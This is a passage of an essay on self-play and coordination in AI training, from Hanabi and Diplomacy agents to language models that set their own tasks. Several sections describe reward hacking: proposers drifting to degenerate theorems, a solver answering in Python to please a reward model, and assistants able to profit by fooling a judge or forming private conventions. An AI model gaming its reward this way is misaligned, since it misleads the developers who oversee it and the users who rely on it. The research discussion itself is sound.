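Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two or more players build a stack of cards in each of five colours, for up to 25 points. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. A hint can only point out which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number, so good teams need conventions that give hints extra meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams of separately trained learning agents scored slightly above zero. The game is still a standard test of play with unfamiliar partners, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) notes.

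Swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so Other-Play shows each copy a different shuffling of them. A private code such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, starting from a self-play method called SAD. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each card was playable:

| Method | Score with itself | Score with the other 11 agents |
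| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are almost identical, so a developer couldn't tell from self-play alone which agents could work with others.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot, running out of lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 points with a leading self-play bot, running out of lives in 85%. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Its conventions were therefore fairly stable across training runs,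 but people still couldn't follow them.

A good score doesn't mean that people like the partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played with different agents without being told which was which. Their scores with Other-Play and with a hand-written program called SmartBot did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hanabi experiment with 241 people, run to look for properties of an agent that developers can measure without human players and that predict how much people like it as a partner.

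Human data can also help. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents that learned from records of human games did better with unfamiliar human partners than experts with over 500 hours of play did. Many of these experts normally play with people they know, so the test didn't suit them particularly well.

### Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. Carroll and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in five kitchens. The first kind trained only with copies of itself or with a small population of similar agents. The second trained with a simple model of human play, fitted to a few games between people in each kitchen.

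Sixty people then each played with one agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant without the 41 games in which people had mostly tested or obstructed the agent. With those games included, its advantage over plain self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

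The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the upper of two pots, and waited there while their human partner filled the lower one. In another they walked only one way around a central counter, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The gap between the two kinds of agent was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. Users may adapt to a language model's odd conventions in the same way.

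An agent can also learn to handle several conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one of these kitchens. Only the agent trained for a diverse set of conventions scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### DORA's two results in Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, and they all reveal their orders at the same time. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, explain why players need allies. All units are equally strong, so if France and Germany each order a unit into Burgundy, neither gets in. If a second unit, either France's own or another country's,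 supports the French move, France has two units against one and succeeds.

In Diplomacy, support works only if it names the exact move that the other unit makes, so conventions form about who attacks and who supports. For example, France and Italy might each have a unit next to Munich and want to take it from Germany. Either can attack while the other supports, but if both attack or both support, they fail. The players' scores always add up to 1, but France and Italy can still gain together at Germany's expense.

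*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. On each turn, a network proposes some of the more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, and a regret-based search finds an approximate equilibrium among those proposed. DORA then trains its networks on the results.

DORA, trained with this method, was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still highly exploitable, since an agent trained specifically to beat it won up to 90.5% of games.

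They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and played one copy of an agent against six copies of another. An equal share of the points is 14.3%. SearchBot, in the table below, combines search with networks trained on human games. The human-initialised agent was trained with DORA's method but started from networks trained on human games and kept using the original network to propose moves during training.

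| Lone agent | Six other agents | Lone agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA among human-like agents scored slightly below an equal share, while a lone human-like agent among DORAs lost badly. The most informative comparison is between two DORA runs, each of which did badly at a table full of agents from the other. Both runs used the same method, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain these results. More probably, each run had settled on its own conventions. The human-initialised agent did very well among SearchBots and very badly among DORAs, which also suggests that an agent's score depends on whose conventions are in use.

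### Keeping close to human play

An agent called Diplodocus, from *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), builds on an earlier method called piKL. It adds a penalty for departing from human play. If μ is a network trained to predict human moves, each player i tries to maximise

uᵢ(π) − τ KL(πᵢ, μᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's expected score. The search raises the probability of moves that have earned more so far, as in the low-regret methods described earlier, but also pulls the policy towards μ. As the search continues, the policy approaches

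π(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

where Q(a) is the average score of move a against the other players' moves in the search. This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with human play as the reference policy.

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second move would raise the player's expected score from 0.20 to 0.21. The policy chooses the second move 11% of the time with τ = 0.1, 23% of the time with τ = 0.01, and practically always with τ = 0.0001.

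Diplodocus uses a range of values for τ because some people play more carefully than others. For each player, including itself, the search draws τ at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Diplodocus then uses 0.0001 for the move it actually plays, except on the first turn. It thus models the other players as roughly human and chooses a strong response to them.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous people. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. BRBot, the third agent in the table, had trained to play the best response to the human-imitation network. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the values of τ they used in training. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and their starting countries:

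| Agent | Score with people (± standard error) | Rank | Score in a mixed group of programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% |

The difference between DORA and the other three is large. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or better than BRBot in games with people, although it has a clear lead over BRBot in games among programs. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

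Starting from human data was not enough. An agent that started from networks trained on human games but learned without the penalty scored only 15% among the programs, and its moves became less human as training went on. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that the last iterate of their search converges, but only in two-player zero-sum games. For the seven-player game they prove low regret on the penalised payoff. That doesn't explain why Diplodocus plays well with people, which is probably because μ describes how they play.

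### Noam Brown on giving up equilibrium

Noam Brown worked on Libratus, Pluribus, DORA and Diplodocus. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said he first approached Diplomacy as he had poker, planning to compute an equilibrium policy and play it against everyone. He found that this didn't work in a game with room for collaboration. He compared the situation to sitting at a table of French speakers, where it makes more sense to switch to French than to keep speaking English. His team therefore moved from equilibrium towards modelling the other players and responding to them.

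The same research programme led to Cicero, which played the full game in 2022, including negotiation in ordinary language, and ranked in the top 10% of human players. A planning system chose Cicero's intended moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit them. Brown said many safety researchers liked this design because it made the system's intentions easy to inspect and control.

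Brown's change of approach gives up some protection against exploitation. As he pointed out for poker, an opponent who anticipates how a player will adapt can exploit that player. The change was worthwhile in Diplomacy because the equilibrium policy offered no such protection with seven players.

### Deal or No Deal

DORA started with no knowledge of how people play, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human text. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested whether this training helps strategies learned in self-play work with people. They used a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item. The players exchange messages and then submit separate proposals for who gets what. If the proposals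 don't match, both score zero.

If X and Y are the values of what the two players receive, the first player's payoff is X + λY and the second's is Y + λX. Liao and colleagues used λ = 1 for a cooperative game, λ = 0 for a mixed one and λ = −1 for a strictly competitive one. In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average payoffs. They ran up to ten rounds, and 60 people played against models from different stages of the mixed and cooperative versions, for a total of 1,175 games. The table gives the average score before training and the best average afterwards:

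| Payoffs | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Most of the improvement from self-play held up when the model played with people, except in the strictly competitive game, where the minimax theorem applies. In that game, the model reached more agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4 and often couldn't reach a deal with people.

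The competitive payoffs make this less surprising. A player who claims every item scores at least zero, because the other player either makes a conflicting proposal or has asked for nothing. Claiming everything is therefore a minimax policy that no opponent can beat, though it is useless to anyone who wants to make a deal.

The gains in the other two games came mostly from learning the rules. Before training, GPT-3.5 agreed with itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or submitted invalid proposals. After training in the mixed game, it agreed with itself in 96.4% of games and with people in 76.5%. When mixed games with people ended in agreement, models from later rounds scored no higher than those from earlier ones. Only 49% of all mixed games and 38% of cooperative games with people ended in a deal that neither player could improve without hurting the other.

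Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on successful GPT-4 dialogues had nearly the same effect without self-play, raising its cooperative score with people to 11.0. Self-play then added at most 0.7 points. The study is good evidence that a pretrained model can still communicate with people after several rounds of self-play, but it offers little evidence that self-play taught the model to negotiate.

Liao and colleagues suggest that a language model may behave more like a population of partners than a single one, because it learned from many people's writing. They also note that ten rounds may be too few for private conventions to develop. In the cooperative game, scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

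### A partner with an unknown goal

A person may differ from self-play partners in goals as well as conventions. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person playing Overcooked wants to make tomato soup. The agent has trained with many self-play partners, but all of them tried to make the onion soup that scores best. The agent ignores what the person is doing and adds onions to the tomatoes, which makes the soup worthless.

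An assistance game builds this uncertainty into the rules. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the current state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ is the goal. The goal could be the blueprint of a house or the tests that code should pass. Only the person knows θ, so the assistant must infer it from the person's actions. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

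Suppose 60% of the users who send a certain request want answer A and 40% want answer B. The right answer is worth 1 to them and the wrong one 0. A clarifying question followed by the right answer is worth 0.9, because it takes longer. Asking is worth 0.9 on average and guessing A is worth 0.6, so the best assistant asks. But in the preference game, everyone who wants A prefers to get it at once, so A beats the question by 60% to 40%. A also beats B by the same margin, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always guesses A. This happens even if the judge's preferences match users' perfectly and take the whole conversation into account.

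*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Before this, researchers had solved only small assistance games. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and the assistant can't see which one the person wants. Each correct block scores 1 and each mistake scores −1. AssistanceZero uses AlphaZero's tree search, but its network also predicts the goal and the person's next action, because the search can't calculate either from the rules.

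To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of the person. They compared several by how much of a house each completed alone in five minutes:

| Model of the person | Share of the house completed |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 97% |
| Imitation of human players | 17% |
| piKL (imitation and search) | 44% |
| Real people | 42% |

AlphaZero performed too well to be a realistic model of a person, and pure imitation performed too poorly. piKL, the method also used in Diplomacy, came closest to people's speed and predicted their actions nearly as well as imitation did.

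With the piKL model as the builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3% and saved four actions. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with RLHF, which would have required people to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

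The method fixes a model of the person and trains the assistant to respond to it, instead of looking for an equilibrium between the person and the assistant. This avoids the problem of many equilibria but makes the result depend on that model. In one Overcooked experiment, a planning agent with a slightly wrong human model got stuck in loops and scored very little.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one model play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, while another judges whether the assistant completed it. Because the judge sees the task description, the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. It could still gain by fooling the judge, whereas in Minecraft the program could check every block against the blueprint. The simulated user would also have to resemble real users.

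### Two uses of the KL penalty

The penalties in Diplomacy and in language model training have the same formula but different purposes. Diplodocus uses the penalty mainly to predict the other players, with a reference policy that imitates people like them. It almost drops the penalty when it chooses its own move. It can do this because the rules determine the final score, so a strange but effective move still earns points.

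In language model training, the penalty applies to the model's own answers. It keeps them close to a reference policy that learned from human text, which helps preserve ordinary language and other shared conventions. It also keeps them in the range where the judge is likely to be accurate. A developer who weakened the penalty as much as Diplodocus does would give the model more room to exploit the judge's errors. Since the reference policy in a preference game only writes answers, the penalty provides no prediction of what the user will do next.

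A closer equivalent of Diplodocus would use two penalties. A strong one would keep a simulated user's messages close to those of real users, and a separate one would limit the assistant according to how much the developer trusts the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment already includes the first penalty, using piKL to keep the simulated builder close to human play.

### Is the user an opponent in a preference game?

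A defender of preference games can reply that a model always plays against another model, not the user, and wins by writing a response that the judge prefers, which a user would usually prefer too.

This reply answers the objection based on DORA. In Diplomacy or the lever game, copies of an agent gain by coordinating with each other, so a private convention helps them. In a preference game, copies always split the payoff equally and don't need to understand each other, and an answer in a private code would lose to one the judge can read. A convention could still develop between the model and an automatic judge, much as the judges in the preference leakage experiments favoured the style of their own student models.

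But the user isn't a partner in this game either, because the user has no move that reveals a goal and the model gets no reward for finding it out. Training can therefore favour a model that guesses over one that asks. A developer could fix this by training on whole conversations, with a copy of the model as the user and a shared reward for completing the task. But the two copies would then gain by coordinating with each other, as in the lever game, and could develop shortcuts that real users don't know.

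## Can a model set its own tasks and keep improving?

Self-play in Go doesn't need anyone to write exercises. Every game starts from an empty board, and the opponent creates harder positions as it improves. These positions stay relevant because a player can only make the game harder by playing moves that the other side answers badly. Even the ring attack on KataGo exposed a real weakness at Go.

A language model that trains on a fixed set of problems has no such opponent. Once it solves all of them every time, its attempts all earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Several research groups have therefore made the model write its own tasks. As the proposer, the model writes a task, and as the solver, it attempts that task several times. The solver earns a reward for good answers, and the proposer earns one for tasks the solver finds hard.

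### Paying for difficulty

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, use the simplest version of this reward to train a model that answers questions with a search engine. If a share s(q) of the solver's attempts at task q succeed, the proposer receives

R(q) = 1 − s(q)

The solver's average reward is s(q), so the two rewards add up to 1 and the game is constant-sum. But a minimax policy guarantees very little here. If the proposer can write even one impossible task, every solver's worst-case payoff is zero, so every solver is a minimax policy, including one that answers at random.

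Lu and colleagues test each task to exclude impossible ones. They give the proposer an answer, and it searches for facts to build a question from. The question counts only if the solver can answer it when given the documents the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones. Other methods commonly use a rule that takes less computation, which is to give the proposer no reward for a task that the solver never solves.

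Neither rule excludes useless difficulty. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each of these tasks:

| Task | Attempts solved | 1 − s | 1 − s, but zero if never solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add two small numbers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the flaw in a short argument | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply two 30-digit numbers without a calculator | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Answer a question whose answer key is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

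Multiplying two 30-digit numbers digit by digit takes 900 single-digit products, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A computer can check the answer exactly, so the payoff is always correct. But the task teaches the solver little beyond keeping track of intermediate results, which a calculator does better. Once the solver masters 30 digits, the proposer can move on to 31, so the tasks can keep getting harder without teaching much else.

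Rewarding the proposer most for tasks of medium difficulty doesn't solve this, because it can choose numbers of a length that the solver gets right half the time. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried such a reward in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes and solves programming puzzles and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The proposer's reward was 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so it was highest when half of them did. Final accuracy on the validation problems fell by 2%.

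### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to everyday instructions, which have no answer key, so a reward model scores each answer. The solver is trained to raise this score, and the proposer (called the challenger in the paper) receives a reward of −V(q), where V(q) is the average score of the answers to its request q. A single Llama model with 3 billion parameters plays both roles, and a KL penalty discourages it from writing meaningless strings.

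Some runs still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver commonly learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not anyone had asked for code. They fixed this by adding a quality score. A copy of the original model awards each exchange up to seven points, for example for a clear request and for an answer that addresses it. With V_Q(q) as the average quality score, the average payoffs become

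solver: V(q) + V_Q(q)

challenger: −V(q) + V_Q(q)

These add up to 2V_Q(q), so the game is no longer zero-sum. The players still compete over the reward model's score, but both gain from a clear request with a useful answer. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The measured benefit was modest. The starting model had already trained on a standard set of instructions, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original Llama's 40.9% of the time. (Ties count separately, so the original would score about 33% against itself.) Self-play with the quality score raised that rate to 43.1%, while self-play without the score lowered it to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a set of 80 conversational prompts, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance fell on another set, made up of typical chatbot requests.

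The quality score didn't keep the tasks sensible either. After 1,000 iterations, the challenger generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's response included a warning that this might be impossible, but still gave a design, which assumed a water pressure about 1,000 times that at sea level when the true figure is about 11 times. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's judgement limits what the method can achieve.

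### Self-Guided Self-Play

An exact checker would catch an error like that, but a proposer can exploit its reward even when the checker is perfect. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that this is why earlier methods stop improving during long runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, works on 3,323 maths problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In each round, the solver attempts every problem eight times. For each problem that remains unsolved, the proposer writes an easier, related one for the solver to practise on.

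A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the proposer's work. It gives 0 to 5 points for relevance to the unsolved problem, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, the whole score is zero. The proposer's reward is

R = (1 − s) × guide score

The first factor drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

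Bailey and colleagues also ran the method without the guide. After about four million attempted proofs, the proposer drifted towards theorems whose conclusions were long lists of statements joined by "or". Such theorems eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than in the run with the guide, but they didn't help it solve the original problems.

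The guide changed the tasks more than the results. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so the guide's 1.6-point advantage is probably real but small. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem mattered more. Without either an unsolved problem or the guide, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems, which levelled off about 7% below the full method. Lean checked every proof in these runs.

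The guide's formula suggests why the unsolved problem matters. A relevant lemma might score 4 for relevance and full marks for clarity, for a total of 7. If the solver proves it half the time, the proposer earns 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. An unrelated but clearly written theorem scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the proposer also earns 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. The guide therefore penalizes ugly problems heavily but irrelevant ones only moderately.

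After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved with four attempts at each (pass@4). By then, the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. The result shows that long self-play can make up for size on a fixed list of problems, but not that it makes the small model a better prover in general.

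Self-Guided Self-Play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Bailey and colleagues picked those problems because one ordinary run had failed on them, so a second ordinary run would probably have solved a few too. Still, the number that Self-Guided Self-Play solved grew steadily throughout training, as we would expect if the easier problems were helping the model learn to solve harder ones.

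People supplied part of the guide's judgement. Bailey and colleagues read problems from a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them and based the scoring instructions on those notes. They kept the guide fixed during training but expect the hardest problems to need one that learns.

### Different words, same skill

R-Zero, a method from 2025, uses neither an answer key nor a checker. The solver answers each maths question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that agree with that answer or the share that disagree, whichever is smaller, minus a penalty for repetition.

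Suppose six of ten attempts make the same mistake and the other four are right. The proposer gets a reward of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. The solver gets a reward for the six wrong attempts and nothing for the four correct ones, so it learns the mistake.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a question can return in the next round or appear again in the same batch with different wording. The paper's examples include three ways of asking how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. Other questions require the same method and change only the numbers or the setting, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits that becomes one about cars and motorcycles.

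R-Diverse has another model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, with neutral variable names. It then penalizes programs that resemble earlier ones, including those from previous rounds. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero after three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero after five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
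| R-Diverse after three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse after five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Zero lost nearly all its gain on the smaller model and about a quarter of it on the larger one. GPT-4o, acting as a strict judge of repetition, found that the share of R-Zero's new questions that repeated the technique of an earlier question rose from 71% at first to 84% by the end. For R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53%.

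R-Diverse still takes its answers from majority votes, so its gains over five rounds suggest that wrong labels were not the only cause of R-Zero's decline, and perhaps not the main one. But five rounds is a short test, with only 75 training steps for the solver.

### Entropy collapse

Proposer and solver training also needs a solver whose attempts at a task differ. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are, and a solver with entropy close to zero writes almost the same answer every time. It therefore tends to get a task right on every attempt or on none. In either case, the proposer gets no information about which tasks are at the edge of the solver's ability.

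Chae and colleagues measured entropy while training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with Absolute Zero. Entropy fell in both models, at different speeds, and stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role. Freezing the proposer slowed the fall, possibly because a single network normally receives updates for both roles.

When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with CISPO, a popular algorithm, the solver's entropy collapsed and its success rates bunched at 0% and 100%. The proposer then got no reward for almost all of its tasks, so it stopped learning. The final result was about the same as training without a proposer. Entropy stayed stable with their preferred algorithm, which reinforces correct proofs only on problems that the solver gets right at most half the time.

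Low entropy may also limit what self-play can add. Chae and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for models before and after Absolute Zero training. The trained models did better when k was small. When k was large, the original models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though that lead was not statistically significant. Training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already find.

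Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that self-play can't reach solutions to which the original model assigns no probability. A language model assigns some probability to every string, so the practical limit is whether a solution ever turns up in the samples. Training on easier problems first can move that limit, because success on them may make the right approach to a harder problem more likely. Absolute Zero's proposer writes harder puzzles over time, but unlike Bailey and colleagues' proposer, it doesn't aim them at particular unsolved problems.

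### Training on real games

Another approach skips the proposer and returns to games with fixed rules and a real opponent. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) and a negotiation game. The rules determine who wins, and the opponent improves along with the model. Whether skill at these games is useful for anything else needs to be tested.

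SPIRAL reports that training on Kuhn poker alone raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on reasoning benchmarks from 33.1% to 41.4%, and training on all three games raised it to 42.3%. Imitating 25,000 expert games raised it only to 38.4%. The Qwen model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of its gain may come from learning to reason at length and present an answer properly. A stronger model that had already learned to reason improved much less, from 59.7% to 61.7%.

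Self-play on games can fail because one network plays both sides, and its expected result depends on which side it has. In tic-tac-toe, for example, moving first is an advantage. When SPIRAL did not track a separate average result for each role and game, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost none within 200 steps.

Throughout training, the model won between 50% and 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Its developers take this as a sign that the challenge stayed steady. But a policy can beat its recent versions without making progress, as the rock-paper-scissors run showed. These games are also small enough for a program to solve completely, so the model must eventually run out of things to learn from them.

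Li and colleagues' comparison gives SPIRAL an average of 47.0 on the seven maths benchmarks, above the untrained 4B model's 42.6 and below R-Zero's best 49.1. A later study tests the broader idea that games teach general reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, a team that includes several of SPIRAL's developers, trained a model to write new games as computer programs and then play them. For each game, the model also writes a hint. Part of the designer's reward is the benefit of that hint:

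R = average result with the hint − average result without it

An impossible game gets no reward, since the hint doesn't help. Multiplying 30-digit numbers gets little if advice about partial products doesn't make the solver less likely to make a mistake. But a guessing game with an arbitrary secret rule could get a large reward while teaching the solver nothing. Liu and colleagues give the hint term a weight of 0.4 and put the remaining 0.6 on games that the solver wins about half the time, so useless games of the right difficulty can still be rewarded.

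After 400 steps, a 30-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks had risen from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for the better of two methods that used a fixed set of tasks. The gains were uneven:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths, 2025 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| Competition maths, 2026 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Programming | 43.2 | 47.3 |
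| Generated maths puzzles | 45.0 | 63.3 |
| Generated algorithm puzzles | 18.0 | 32.1 |

Skills learned in the games transferred well to other puzzles, somewhat to science and programming, and hardly at all to competition maths. This result and SPIRAL's small gain on a model that could already reason suggest that games are a poor substitute for practice in a subject that a model has already been trained on intensively.

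The designer also needed outside material. It normally received a new document from a collection of maths and science texts before writing each game. Without these documents, it produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

### What an exact checker restores

| Method | Source of reward | Observed failure | Sustained gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language Self-Play | Reward model, plus the model's own quality score | Python answers to most requests, without the quality score | One gain measured at the end of training |
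| R-Zero | Majority vote | Repeated skills, then falling scores | About three rounds |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote, with a memory of past tasks | Over half of new questions still repeat old techniques | All five rounds tested |
| Absolute Zero | Running the code | Falling entropy, and no advantage when the model gets many attempts | Not measured in rounds |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the games | Reasoning disappears unless each role has its own average | At least 384 steps |
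| SPADE | Programs that the model writes | The same maze 41 times, without outside documents | 400 steps |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean, plus a guide | Long "or" theorems, without the guide | 200 rounds |

Gains last longest in methods where a program decides whether an attempt succeeded, though this isn't a controlled comparison because the models, budgets and tasks all differ. For example, a round of Self-Guided Self-Play includes more than 26,000 attempts at the original problems, while a round of R-Diverse trains its solver for 15 steps. Still, rewards based on a model's own answers seem to stop producing gains early. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two maths models that trained on their own selected answers. Both improved for three rounds, one from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other from 45.3 to 50.6, and then gained little or got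 worse.

An exact checker makes the assumption of exact payoffs hold again. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its premises, so the solver can't gain by impressing a judge. Code tests are less exact, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. When a model writes its own tests, as in SPADE, the computer applies them exactly, but they may measure the wrong thing.

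A checker doesn't ensure that tasks are relevant to the final goal. When Bailey and colleagues' proposer couldn't see the original problems, it didn't help solve them, even though every proof was correct. In Go, relevance isn't a separate assumption because the training task and the final goal are the same game. When a model sets its own tasks, their relevance has to come from a list of unsolved problems, a collection of human documents or a guide whose criteria people wrote.

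### Helpfulness and values

A program can check some parts of helpfulness exactly, such as whether code runs, a summary stays under 100 words or a calculation is right. Self-play on such tasks may make an assistant more capable, but it won't necessarily make it more honest or better at judging when to refuse. None of the experiments with exact checkers measured honesty or judgment about refusals.

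Both halves of the method become unreliable for a request such as "How should I tell my parents that I'm leaving university?" A majority vote among the model's own answers shows which advice it gives most often, which may just reflect a consistent bias. The proposer's reward is also no longer meaningful, because a low score might result from a difficult request, a confused request or a judge with unusual preferences. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about creative writing and scientific hypotheses, where success rates can't define difficulty as they do in maths. Their survey finds that most self-play research is in fields where a program can check the answers.

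Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful that perfect verification may not be necessary, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own work imperfectly. R-Diverse gives this some support, but its evidence comes from maths. Independent attempts at a maths problem tend to agree on the right answer more than on any particular wrong one, and nobody has shown that attempts at giving advice agree in this way.

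Written criteria may help. Yu and colleagues gave nine judges 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, people reading the proposer's theorems could see at once that long strings of "or" were junk. But to write criteria for personal advice, people would first have to agree on what a good answer is and which situations a model ought to practise.

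## Can a useful zero-sum game be designed for alignment?

In a preference game, neither model can tell the judge what is wrong with the other's answer, so the judge has to spot a confident mistake like E without help. Other games make more use of the conflict between the players. In debate, each model tries to show the judge the other's mistakes. In attacker and defender training, one model writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and the other has to respond safely. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that few problems are two-player zero-sum games by default, so developers have to create the opposition.

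### How debate is meant to reward honesty

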